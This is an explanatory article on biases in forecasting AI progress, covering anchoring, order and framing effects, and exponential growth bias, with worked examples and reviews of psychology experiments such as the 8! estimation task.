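# Biases in expert forecasts of AI progress: anchoring, order effects and exponential growth

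## What counts as a bias in a forecast of compounding progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or how much money it will earn, by some later date. The forecasters include AI researchers, practised forecasters from outside the field and interested members of the public. Many of the quantities they predict have compounded, growing by a roughly constant percentage each period, so that the amount added keeps increasing. Since 1975 psychologists have published experiments in which people underestimate such growth, which raises the question of why someone who knows a field might misjudge where its growth leads.

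Some forecast error comes from ignorance of the future, which no skill removes. A researcher in 2024 could not know which ideas would work in 2025. But errors may also come from the way people estimate, and expertise doesn't obviously prevent those. In their classic article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) wrote that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases as laymen "when they think intuitively". That condition matters because a forecaster who fits a curve to data is not relying on intuition alone.

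### Growth by doubling

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage follows the formula

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the value at the start, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity becomes twice as large.

One quantity that people forecast this way is an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months. After three years it will have doubled six times, to 2^6 = 64 hours. A forecaster who sees it rise by one hour in the first six months, and expects another hour every six months after that, predicts seven hours. Her forecast is too low by a factor of about nine, even though she has the starting value and the first increase right.

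Subtraction is a poor way to score her. It gives a miss of 57 hours, which would be trifling if the true value were 1,000 and is enormous when the true value is 64. Division works better, and logarithms better still, because they turn the curve into a straight line:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

On this scale, every doubling counts as one step, wherever on the curve it happens. The forecaster's error is log₂(7/64), or about 3.2 doublings too low. Multiplying by the doubling time converts this error into time. At six months per doubling, her forecast is about 19 months behind actual progress.

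Measuring error on the wrong scale can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose the true value is 64 hours, and one forecaster answers 32 while another answers 128. Each is off by one doubling, in opposite directions. Averaging the raw answers gives 80 hours, which suggests that the pair leaned high, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives 64.

The effect of a small mistake about the growth rate also increases with the length of the forecast. Someone who thinks the doubling time is eight months when it is six will be too low by half a doubling after one year, one and a half doublings (a factor of 2.8) after three years, and three doublings (a factor of eight) after six years. This mistake can come from an honest misreading of patchy data rather than from bias.

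Writers on AI often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each equal to about 3.3 doublings. For benchmarks, percentage points are usually a more sensible measure of forecast error than either unit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which developers score their models, and the score cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 25% has only two doublings left.

### Anchors, order, wording and straight lines

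An anchor is a number that a person has in mind, or has just seen, before making an estimate, such as the asking price of a house. The anchoring effect is the shift of the estimate towards the anchor, and experimenters measure it by giving different anchors to different groups. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

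They explained the gap between 25 and 45 as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people move away from the anchor step by step and stop too soon. This is a theory about how people reached their estimates, and it could be wrong even if the gap the experimenters observed is real.

An order effect is a change in an answer caused only by the order in which factors, evidence or questions are presented. For example, a hiring panel might rate the same two candidates differently depending on which one it interviewed first. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students gave different estimates of the same product depending on whether the numbers were listed in ascending or descending order.

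A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by wording the same question differently, as when a shopper prefers mince that is "80% lean" to mince that is "20% fat". *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the standard demonstration, in which respondents were told of a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72% of 152 respondents chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22% of a separate group of 155 did. AI forecasting questions can also be worded in two equivalent ways. A fixed-years question asks how likely an event is by a given year, and a fixed-probabilities question asks by which year the event reaches a given probability. A consistent person's answers to the two would lie on a single curve.

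Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity will grow when it increases by a constant percentage. Savings that earn 7% a year grow by 97% in ten years, but people with the bias give an estimate closer to 70%, the growth without compounding. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes the bias as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions when judging them intuitively. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff) attributes it to neglect of compounding and retells the legend of a ruler who granted the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board and twice as many for each square after it. Although the first eight squares required only 255 grains, the whole board required more rice than the kingdom had.

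### What people forecast about AI, and who does it

Some forecasts are about quantities that anyone can check about a year later. At the end of 2024, for *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) invited anyone to predict the state of AI a year ahead, and 421 people did. A participant who later reviewed their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence counted five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities), one about revenue and one about how much the public would care about AI.

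The survey was open, and its organisers recruited respondents mainly through their posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as fairly junior, with fairly short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though a few were established forecasters. The respondents' errors are therefore useful evidence about people like them, but only weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

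Other forecasts concern dates decades away. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a survey a year later. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and its human researchers checked it. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for a less demanding version of human-level AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts on general questions, have also given their views on AI. Because human-level AI has not arrived, none of these groups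 has a track record of predicting its arrival.

### When an error is a bias

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that respondents to the 2025 survey put the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at about half of its actual value, an error of about one doubling on a logarithmic scale. The error alone does not show why their forecasts were too low. Respondents may have anchored on the previous year's revenue or assumed linear growth when growth was exponential. They may also have reasoned well from a growth rate that later rose. Or the outcome may have been one they had considered possible but unlikely, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one result in five fall outside their 80% ranges.

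The miss on revenue also does not establish a general direction of error. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group was about right on benchmarks and expected the public to care more about AI than it did. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue, and remarked that this is the reverse of conventional wisdom. Having hundreds of respondents does not settle the matter, because the survey included only one revenue question and so provided only one revenue outcome to compare their forecasts with.

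A bias is an error that persists in one direction. If each error is e = log₂(forecast/outcome), the bias is the average of e over many questions. Errors of +2, −2, +1 and −1 average to zero, so a forecaster who makes them has a lot of scatter but no bias. If the error is −1 every time, each forecast is half the outcome, and a reader could correct the bias by doubling every number. Scatter comes partly from missing information and partly from noise, meaning irrelevant factors that push judgments sometimes up and sometimes down.

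Ville Satopää, Barbara Mellers and colleagues built a statistical model to separate bias, information and noise, and applied it to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Bias, Information, Noise* reports that a surprising share of the improvement in accuracy came from less noise. Knowledge at Wharton interviewed Mellers and Satopää and reported that noise mattered much more than they had expected. Forecasters in the tournaments estimated the probabilities of events, not compounding quantities, so the proportions may well differ for AI. Still, bias is a poor default explanation for a missed forecast, since the error may have come from noise.

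One sort of evidence for a bias is a long run of errors in the same direction over independent questions, but independence is hard to establish in forecasts of AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. An advance of that kind is seldom confined to one test, because the methods that make a model better at mathematics may also make it better at programming and science. Forecasters who failed to foresee the advance would then be too low on all three subjects, and their errors would be closer to one error counted three times than to three independent ones. Similarly, a year of unexpectedly slow progress could make their forecasts too high on all three.

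Statistics has a formula for the damage. If n questions have errors of equal variance, and any two of them correlate to the degree ρ, they carry as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would. Twenty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones. The 0.5 is an illustration and not a measurement, but even a correlation of 0.2 would cut the twenty to about four. People tend not to notice this. As Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, inputs that repeat one another make people more confident in a prediction while making the prediction less accurate, and someone who tallies missed AI benchmarks is in just that position.

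Even a run of independent errors would not establish their cause. In one of Levy and Tasoff's tasks, subjects had to work out the value of a savings account into which someone makes regular payments. A third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments. These answers look like underestimates of growth, but they came from trouble with addition. Neglect of compounding cannot explain them, because a person who ignored the interest altogether would still have reached a higher figure.

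Finding a cause requires an experiment, in which the experimenter assigns people to groups at random, changes one thing between the groups, and compares their answers. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from the change. INSEAD (2023), a slide presentation of the noise model, describes such a comparison between a treatment group and a control group. OpenAI announced o3 while the 2025 AI survey was open, so Binksmith and colleagues could compare forecasts from before and after the announcement. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because nobody assigned respondents to answer early or late, and those who answered late had learned something real about AI. If their forecasts were higher, they might have anchored on a new number or responded reasonably to the news.

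Another advantage of experiments is that they don't require the right answer. If researchers given one wording answer 2047 and researchers given an equivalent wording answer 2060, the wording has changed the answer, whatever year HLMI arrives. (These dates are only for illustration. The real 2047 and 2060 came from surveys a year apart, and a year of news is a good reason to change a forecast.) Experiments can therefore produce results now for forecasts of distant dates, while a count of errors has to wait. But they can't show which way forecasts lean outside the experiment. A low anchor pulls estimates down and a high one pulls them up, so researchers still have to find out which anchors influence AI forecasters in practice.

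There are three views of how these biases affect forecasts of AI progress. The first is that experts underestimate progress because they start from present figures and adjust too little. The second is that they err in both directions, often reasonably given what they knew. The third is that their answers depend largely on how the question is worded. The disagreement is about whether forecasters anchor on the starting figure, whether the order in which they consider the factors changes their forecasts, and whether expertise or more time protects them from these effects.

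## Estimating a long product in five seconds

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman wrote a multiplication on a blackboard and gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the result. A group of 114 students saw

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8

and another group of 87 saw the same numbers in descending order, from 8 down to 1. The correct answer is 40,320 either way. (Mathematicians write this product as 8! and call it "eight factorial".) The median estimate was 512 in the ascending group and 2,250 in the descending group.

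The students were in the 10th and 11th grades of college-preparatory schools in Israel, and the experimenters tested them in groups of 20 to 40. Everyone in a group saw the same blackboard, so the experimenters probably assigned each order to whole groups rather than to individual students. The 201 students would then make up only about five to ten groups, and a difference in arithmetic ability between classes could look like an effect of order. The significance test (p < .001) doesn't account for this because it treats the students as independent. A gap of more than four times would be large for a chance difference between groups, but a single experiment of this kind still needs replication.

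### How a partial answer could produce both results

Few people can do the whole multiplication in five seconds. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students did the first few steps from left to right and then extrapolated. What they would have seen by then depends heavily on the order:

| Factors multiplied so far | Ascending order | Descending order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 |
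| 3 | 6 | 336 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 120 | 6,720 |
| 6 | 720 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 40,320 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 40,320 |

After four factors, a student in the ascending group has reached 24 and a student in the descending group has reached 1,680. If both extrapolate too little from there, both answers will be too low, and the ascending student's will be lower.

*Availability* attributed the two medians to first impressions, since a few steps of computation give a poor idea of how fast the product grows. A year later, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman presented the same medians as a case of anchoring and insufficient adjustment, with the partial product as the anchor. They had already adopted this explanation in a research bulletin of July 1973, so new data on this task did not prompt the change. The later explanation matters more for forecasting because the students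 produced their own anchor, and a forecaster who starts from today's figure could do the same.

The idea can be put in a formula. Suppose a student reaches a partial product P, and then covers a fraction a of the remaining distance to the true value T, measured on a logarithmic scale. Her estimate is

E = P · (T/P)^a

If a = 1, she gets the right answer regardless of the order. If a is less than 1, her estimate is too low, and a smaller P makes it even lower. Stopping short can therefore by itself produce both the underestimation and the order effect.

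To illustrate their account, Tversky and Kahneman imagined a student in the descending group getting as far as 8 × 7 × 6, which is 336, and a student in the ascending group getting as far as 24. From those starting points, the median of 2,250 corresponds to a = 0.40 and the median of 512 to a = 0.41. This close match is weak evidence for their account because the starting points were made up, and nobody recorded where the students actually stopped. If students in both groups had multiplied four factors, the descending group would have covered only 9% of the distance and the ascending group 41%.

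Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to the ever-increasing rate at which factorials grow. This fits the ascending order, where each factor is larger than the one before, but not the descending order, where growth slows from × 7 to × 6 and eventually to × 1. A student who reached 336 and assumed that the last step, × 6, would repeat for the five remaining factors would answer about 2.6 million, which is 65 times too high. The descending group's median was 18 times too low, so most of these students can't have been projecting a constant rate of growth. Repeated addition comes much closer to the median. The step from 56 to 336 adds 280, and five more steps of 280 would give 1,736. The estimates look more like linear extrapolation than compounding, though this is only a guess about how the students reasoned.

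### Underestimation is the larger effect

Both groups in this experiment underestimated the product, and their errors were larger than the effect of order. The ascending group's median was too low by a factor of about 79 and the descending group's by a factor of about 18. Changing the order, the effect people usually cite, changed the median by a factor of 4.4.

On a logarithmic scale, the ascending group's estimate was 6.3 doublings too low and the descending group's was 4.2 too low, a difference of 2.1 doublings. Order therefore accounts for about a third of the ascending group's error, and the other two thirds remained even when the large numbers came first.

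People also underestimated totals in other studies in *Availability* that gave them no list of factors to multiply. In one, 54 people looked at two patterns of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. They estimated how many paths led from the top row to the bottom if each path passed through one cross per row. Both patterns have 512 paths, because 8³ = 2⁹. The median estimates were 40 for the first pattern and 18 for the second.

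In another study, 118 people estimated how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. Their estimates were too low for every size except two, the size for which examples come to mind most easily. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, though the right answer is 45 for both, because choosing eight people to serve is the same as choosing two to leave out. So people don't underestimate every combinatorial quantity, but they do underestimate most of the large ones, even when they aren't reading a product from left to right.

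### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Bye, Marupudi and colleagues (2021) describe their study, *Calibration information reduces bias during estimation of factorials*, as the first replication, nearly fifty years after the original. Their 140 participants also mostly underestimated 8!, but estimates did not differ significantly between those who saw the ascending order and those who saw the descending order. The order effect appeared only when the same participants then estimated the product in the opposite order.

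Between-group and within-subject comparisons test different things. In a between-group comparison, each person sees only one version, and people's guesses at large numbers vary so much that a small effect is hard to detect. A within-subject comparison can detect it with fewer people because each person answers both versions and serves as her own control.

When the same person estimates both products, the second answer isn't independent of the first. Someone who has just estimated the ascending product may feel that the descending one, which starts with 8 × 7, looks bigger and should get a higher number. The within-subjects result shows that people who see both versions tend to rate the descending one higher, which is odd, since anyone who noticed that the numbers were the same should have given the same answer twice. But it can't show that someone who saw only one version would have answered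 differently had she seen the other instead. That is the question that matters for forecasting, because a forecaster will usually work through her factors once, in one order.

The lack of a significant difference between the groups should probably not carry much weight. The publication is a one-page conference abstract with no methods section. It doesn't give the median first estimates, so readers can't tell whether the order effect was close to zero or just too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 140. It also leaves out how long participants had to answer.

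A larger study did find the difference between groups. In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) studied which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, give researchers usable answers. They included 8! among several classic effects that attentive participants should reproduce, and randomly assigned each person to one order. The descending order produced higher estimates among workers whom the recruitment company CloudResearch had vetted and approved (p = .001), and in a sample open to any American worker with a good approval record (p = .002). Order had no effect among workers whom the company had blocked for poor data.

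Some of the researchers work at CloudResearch, which benefits if its approved workers look good. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the open sample, where the order effect was about as large.

However, answers ranged from 0 to over 151 billion, and many people gave exactly 40,320, which suggests they used a calculator or a search engine. The paper mentions no five-second limit. Hauser and colleagues analysed the ranks of the answers to keep extreme ones from dominating, and they report no medians. Their study therefore supports an order effect between groups but doesn't show whether it is close to a factor of 4.4.

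It does help explain the earlier null result. The test statistic for the approved workers implies a difference between the two orders of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If the true effect is that large, an experiment with 70 people in each group would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time, so Bye and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence so far is solid that people underestimate 8!, while the order effect is probably real but modest, and the original estimate of its size comes from a single experiment in 1973.

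### Telling people the value of 6! or 10!

The last part of the 2021 experiment may be the most useful for forecasters. After participants had estimated both orders, Bye and colleagues told some of them that 6! is 720 and others that 10! is 3,628,800. Then everyone estimated 8! again. The people who were told 10! gave a median estimate of 38,000, which was not statistically different from the correct answer. The people who were told 6! gave a median of 2,678.5, still about 15 times too low.

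This is surprising because 6! is closer to 8! than 10! is. Getting from 6! to 8! takes multiplying by 7 and 8, a factor of 56, while getting from 10! to 8! takes dividing by 10 and 9, a factor of 90. In effect, the median participant who knew 6! multiplied it by less than 4, while the median participant who knew 10! divided it by about 95.

Insufficient adjustment explains only the 6! group's estimates. People who start from 720 and stop adjusting too soon should end up too low, as that group did. By the same reasoning, people who start from 3.6 million should end up too high, but the 10! group did not. On a logarithmic scale, the 6! group covered about a third of the distance from 720 to the right answer. If the 10! group had covered the same share from its own starting point, its median would have been above 800,000.

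Participants who knew 10! may have done the arithmetic, since dropping two zeros from 3.6 million is easy and gives about 36,000. But 720 × 7 × 8 isn't very hard either, and most of the 6! group evidently didn't work it out. Perhaps 720 seemed compatible with the low guesses people had already made, so they didn't reconsider, whereas a value in the millions made it obvious that something had gone wrong.

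Another possibility is that two errors cancelled. People may have settled on a number between their own low guesses and the very high number the experimenter gave them. Halfway between 512 (the ascending median from 1973) and 10!, on a logarithmic scale, is about 43,000, which would be close to the correct answer only by luck. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling people the value of 12!, which is about 479 million. Participants who did the division would still answer about 40,000, while those who chose the logarithmic midpoint would answer about 500,000.

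The distinction matters when people try to correct low forecasts by showing forecasters a high number. The forecaster in the earlier example expects a time horizon of one hour to reach seven hours in three years, when steady doubling would take it to 64. Telling her that the same trend reaches 256 hours after four years might well raise her estimate. If the number makes her notice the compounding, she has learned something. But if it only pulls her answer upwards, a less accurate number would have moved it too, and whoever chose the number has largely determined her forecast.

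The value of an AI trend in four years' time is itself a forecast, unlike the value of 10!, which is a fact. A safer reference number would come from a completed series, such as how far a comparable technology progressed over a longer period than the one being forecast. That number would be true, although someone would still have to decide which technologies are comparable. Bye and colleagues tested only factorials, so whether any of this improves forecasts is an open question.

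### From a product to a forecast

The students were given all eight factors on the blackboard, so any error had to come from how they combined them. A forecaster also has to estimate the factors, and if she overestimates a growth rate but underestimates its effect, the two errors may cancel. She can't check her answer against the correct one, as we can with 40,320, until the date she is forecasting for.

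The order of the factors can matter only when a forecast combines different ones, such as growth in spending and improvement in algorithms. With a constant doubling time, every factor is 2, so rearranging them changes nothing. People can still underestimate the product even when all the factors are the same.

People who stop short when estimating a product will guess too low if the factors are greater than one, but too high if they are probabilities, because multiplying by a number below one shrinks the product. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced after each draw. Most preferred the run of seven, though its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The anchoring explanation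 is that they started from 90% and did not adjust down far enough. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI requires seven separate breakthroughs, each 90% likely, could make the same mistake and be too confident that it will arrive, even if she also underestimates how fast computing power will grow.

Finally, the students had five seconds and no pencil, while someone forecasting AI progress can usually take an afternoon and use a spreadsheet, which multiplies eight numbers correctly in any order. The experiment is most relevant to quick forecasts people make without calculating, and to the parts of a careful forecast that are still guesses, such as the growth rate.

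## How people misjudge exponential growth

Forecasters usually have to extrapolate from a series of past values, and rarely receive a list of factors to multiply. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people this extrapolation task in 1975, in what Levy and Tasoff believe was the first published experiment on the misperception of exponential growth. One series was an index of upper-air pollution, which was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and people had to estimate its value five years later.

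Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives 22,026 as the best prediction. People's answers to such problems were far lower. Wagenaar and Timmers write in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that people in the earlier studies correctly extended each series by a constant factor, but the factor was much too small because they typically took less than a fifth of the exponent into account. Someone who took exactly a fifth into account would perceive growth of 22% a year instead of 172% and would answer about 400, which is less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase five more times.

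Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, uses this experiment, which scientists increasingly cited during the COVID-19 pandemic, as a case study of flawed research. One weakness of the task is that several answers are defensible. Multiplying repeatedly by the first ratio in the series (7/3) gives about 10,000, and by the second (20/7) about 28,000. Someone who expects governments to act on pollution could reasonably give a much lower answer. Wagenaar and Timmers avoided that last problem in their own experiment by asking what the value would be if the process continued uninhibited, but their students still showed almost no sensitivity to the growth rate.

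These students, 128 psychology undergraduates at Leiden, had 20 seconds for each problem. Some saw only three points on a curve, such as 3, 20 and 148. Others saw seven points on the same curve: 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The seven-point group's answers were lower by a factor of about three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as the points get closer together. If people judge AI the same way, progress would look slower with a new model every month than with one every year, even if both followed the same curve.

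People also see exponential growth as closer to linear when the data are real, unlike the made-up pollution figures. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants didn't have to predict anything, so the error was in how they perceived growth that had already happened.

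### Three formulas for perceived growth

Researchers have proposed several formulas for the growth people perceive. Each can be applied to the earlier example of a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months, reaching 64 hours after three years.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula has two parameters:

x̂(t) = α · x₀ · (1 + r)^(βt)

Here x̂ is the perceived value, x₀ the starting value, r the growth per period and t the number of periods. β shrinks the exponent, and α scales the level, usually upwards, which makes up for some of the shortfall. If β is 0.5, a person perceives only three of the six doublings. If α is 2, she then doubles the result and expects 16 hours.

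Stango and Zinman examined the special case in which α is 1. The same person then expects 8 hours.

Levy and Tasoff combined linear and exponential growth. With c for the share of growth that a person treats as compounding (they call it α), their formula at a constant growth rate is

x̂(T) = x₀ · [(1 + cr)^T + (1 − c)rT]

where T is the number of periods. If c is 1, the person is right. If c is 0, she sees a straight line and expects 7 hours, like the forecaster in the original example. If c is 0.6, the first term gives 1.6^6, or 16.8, the second adds 2.4, and she expects about 19 hours.

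| Formula | Parameters | Expected horizon | Doublings too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and Sagaria | α = 2, β = 0.5 | 16 hours | 2.0 |
| Stango and Zinman | β = 0.5 | 8 hours | 3.0 |
| Levy and Tasoff | c = 0.6 | 19 hours | 1.7 |
| Levy and Tasoff | c = 0 | 7 hours | 3.2 |

Levy and Tasoff object that the older formula predicts errors where people make none. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, it predicts that someone told the horizon doubles every six months will expect it to reach only 1.4 hours after the first doubling period, though no compounding has taken place yet. Three quarters of their sample got one-period questions exactly right. Their formula also predicts that people will underestimate what is left of a shrinking asset, and their data support this. Someone who ignores compounding expects an asset that loses half its value every year to be worthless after two years, but a quarter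 of its value remains.

Their formula also implies that forecasts depend on the length of the period used to describe growth. Growth from 1 hour to 64 hours over three years can be stated as quadrupling every year, doubling every six months or rising by about 12% a month. A person who ignores compounding would expect 10 hours from the first description, 7 from the second and 5.4 from the third. Similarly, participants in Leiden gave lower answers when the same curve was divided into finer steps.

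In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) argued that people perceive exponential growth as polynomial growth, which follows a power of time such as its square or cube. He rejected formulas that describe this perception as exponential growth with a smaller exponent. But an earlier version of his idea implied that people would make higher extrapolations when they saw more data points, and Wagenaar and Timmers found that they made lower ones.

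### A test at 50% a year

For the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 455 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a bank account that started with $1. Each person saw one of six growth rates and the balances for the first three years, then estimated the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. At 50% a year, the correct answers are $3,325 and about $11 million. Of the 82 people who saw this rate, 97.6% guessed too low for year 20, and all guessed too low for year 40. The bias was weaker at 10% a year, where 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40.

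Meikle reports the median size of the error but not the median answer. At the 50% rate, nearly everyone guessed too low, so subtracting the median error from the correct value gives the median answer, about $40 for year 20 and $135 for year 40. Ignoring compounding altogether would give $11 and $21. The typical participant evidently knew that the account would grow faster than linearly, but had little idea how much faster.

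These two medians are hard to fit with one parameter. In Stango and Zinman's formula, a β of about 0.45 matches the median of $40 after 20 years but predicts $1,600 after 40 years. Levy and Tasoff's formula does slightly better, as a c of about 0.385 matches the first median and predicts roughly $1,160 for the second. Both predictions are far above the second median of $135. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula can match both medians, as two free parameters usually can, with a β of 0.15, which is in line with the early experiments. But it also needs an α of about 12, as if people thought the account had started with $12.

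So the formulas describe roughly how much people underestimate growth over a given period, but they are less convincing as explanations of how people think. A correction that worked for three-year forecasts could be much too small for ten-year ones.

### How common the bias is, and whether people notice it

Participants on Mechanical Turk earned 20 cents whatever they answered, so some may not have tried hard. Levy and Tasoff paid for accuracy. They estimated c for each person in a representative sample of Americans, who answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had a c of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1.

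The last figure makes the bias sound more uniform than it is, because it groups someone at 0.95 with someone at zero, and because Levy and Tasoff found considerable measurement error in c. The median is more informative. A person at 0.6 accounts for more than half of the compounding in one sense, but she expects 19 hours in the example above when the right answer is 64.

People who knew that they misjudge exponential growth could compensate by getting help or checking their answers. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether people know this, using 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. A perfect answer to a randomly chosen question earned $25, and students could bid for the right to see the correct answer first. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so seeing the answer was worth about $13.67, but the average bid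 was $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and those with the lowest c tended to be the most overconfident.

Low bids might also come from a dislike of paying for help, although the students had to pass a test on how to bid before starting. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) asked about confidence more directly. They had business students in Germany estimate the probability that each of their answers was within 10% of the truth, and the students greatly overestimated their accuracy.

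The students in California also bid an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, but having one did not significantly improve their answers. Cordes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that help to explain this. A person may be unable to work out 1.07^30 in her head, or she may not realise that she needs to calculate it. A calculator fixes only the first error. A forecaster who uses a spreadsheet to add the same amount each year, for example, will project a straight line even though the arithmetic is correct.

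### Percentages and doubling times

One remedy is to describe the growth differently. Schonger and Sele tested this in March 2020 for their paper *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. Students at Swiss universities read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see growth either as a daily percentage or as the equivalent doubling time. The students gave intuitive estimates of the number of cases 30 days later under slow and fast growth, and then of how many cases the country would avoid by switching from fast to slow growth.

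| Question | Correct answer | Median, percentage group | Median, doubling-time group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

With slow growth, the doubling-time group's median was slightly too high. With fast growth, both groups' medians were too low, but the doubling time reduced the error from about six doublings to about two, and the share of students who underestimated growth from 90% to 67%. Each of these groups had about 110 students, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

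The likely reason is that doublings are easy to count. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, and ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, which some people know and others can work out by repeated doubling. Hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their head. Longer periods alone wouldn't help this much. For a person with a c of 0.6, Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts about 78,000 cases when growth comes in daily steps and 111,000 when it comes in three-day steps, a much smaller difference than the one between the groups.

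Even when growth was described in doubling times, 87% of the students underestimated the effect of slowing the disease down. Doubling times make a single curve easier to follow, but people still judge the gap between two curves poorly. Many AI forecasts require this kind of judgment because they depend on how the growth rate would change if, for example, AI systems started to speed up AI research.

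At the end of the experiment, 83% of the students in the percentage group and 91% of those in the doubling-time group also said that most other participants would underestimate the fast-growing disease. The students studied subjects such as law, medicine and architecture, because the experiment excluded mathematics and science students. Their fee did not depend on accuracy.

Inverting a series, so that growth appears as decline, also reduces the error. Timmers and Wagenaar compared rising series with falling ones, such as an index that drops from 22,026 to 403 in four years and should reach 3 five years later. People extrapolated the falling series better. An AI forecaster could similarly track the falling price of a fixed capability instead of the rising capability that a fixed sum buys, though the experiments did not test this.

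### Why the bias need not appear in dates

Meikle expected exponential growth bias to make people expect AI progress to come later than it does. In September 2017 he asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks, including four that he considered already done, such as beating a professional poker player. The median answer was 2020 for three of the four and 2030 for the other, identifying types of cancer. These answers are weak evidence about how people extrapolate, because even someone who understood compounding well would give a future date for poker if she hadn't heard about that year's tournament.

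A second group of 388 people gave dates for human-level AI or for a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. Human-level AI meant a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the earlier definition of HLMI. The lay median for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2045 in Bostrom and Müller's survey of AI experts. For the Turing test, the lay median was 2030, compared with 2040 for experts. Meikle had predicted that lay people would give later dates than the experts, but they gave earlier ones.

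The experts had answered several years before the lay people, who had seen more recent progress. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. But there is no sign of the delay he predicted, even though almost everyone tested in the same dissertation underestimated 50% growth.

This is partly because he compared lay people with experts and could not check either group's forecasts against the truth. If both groups treat exponential growth as linear, their forecast dates can agree and still all be too late. Such a comparison can detect a bias only if one group has more of it than the other.

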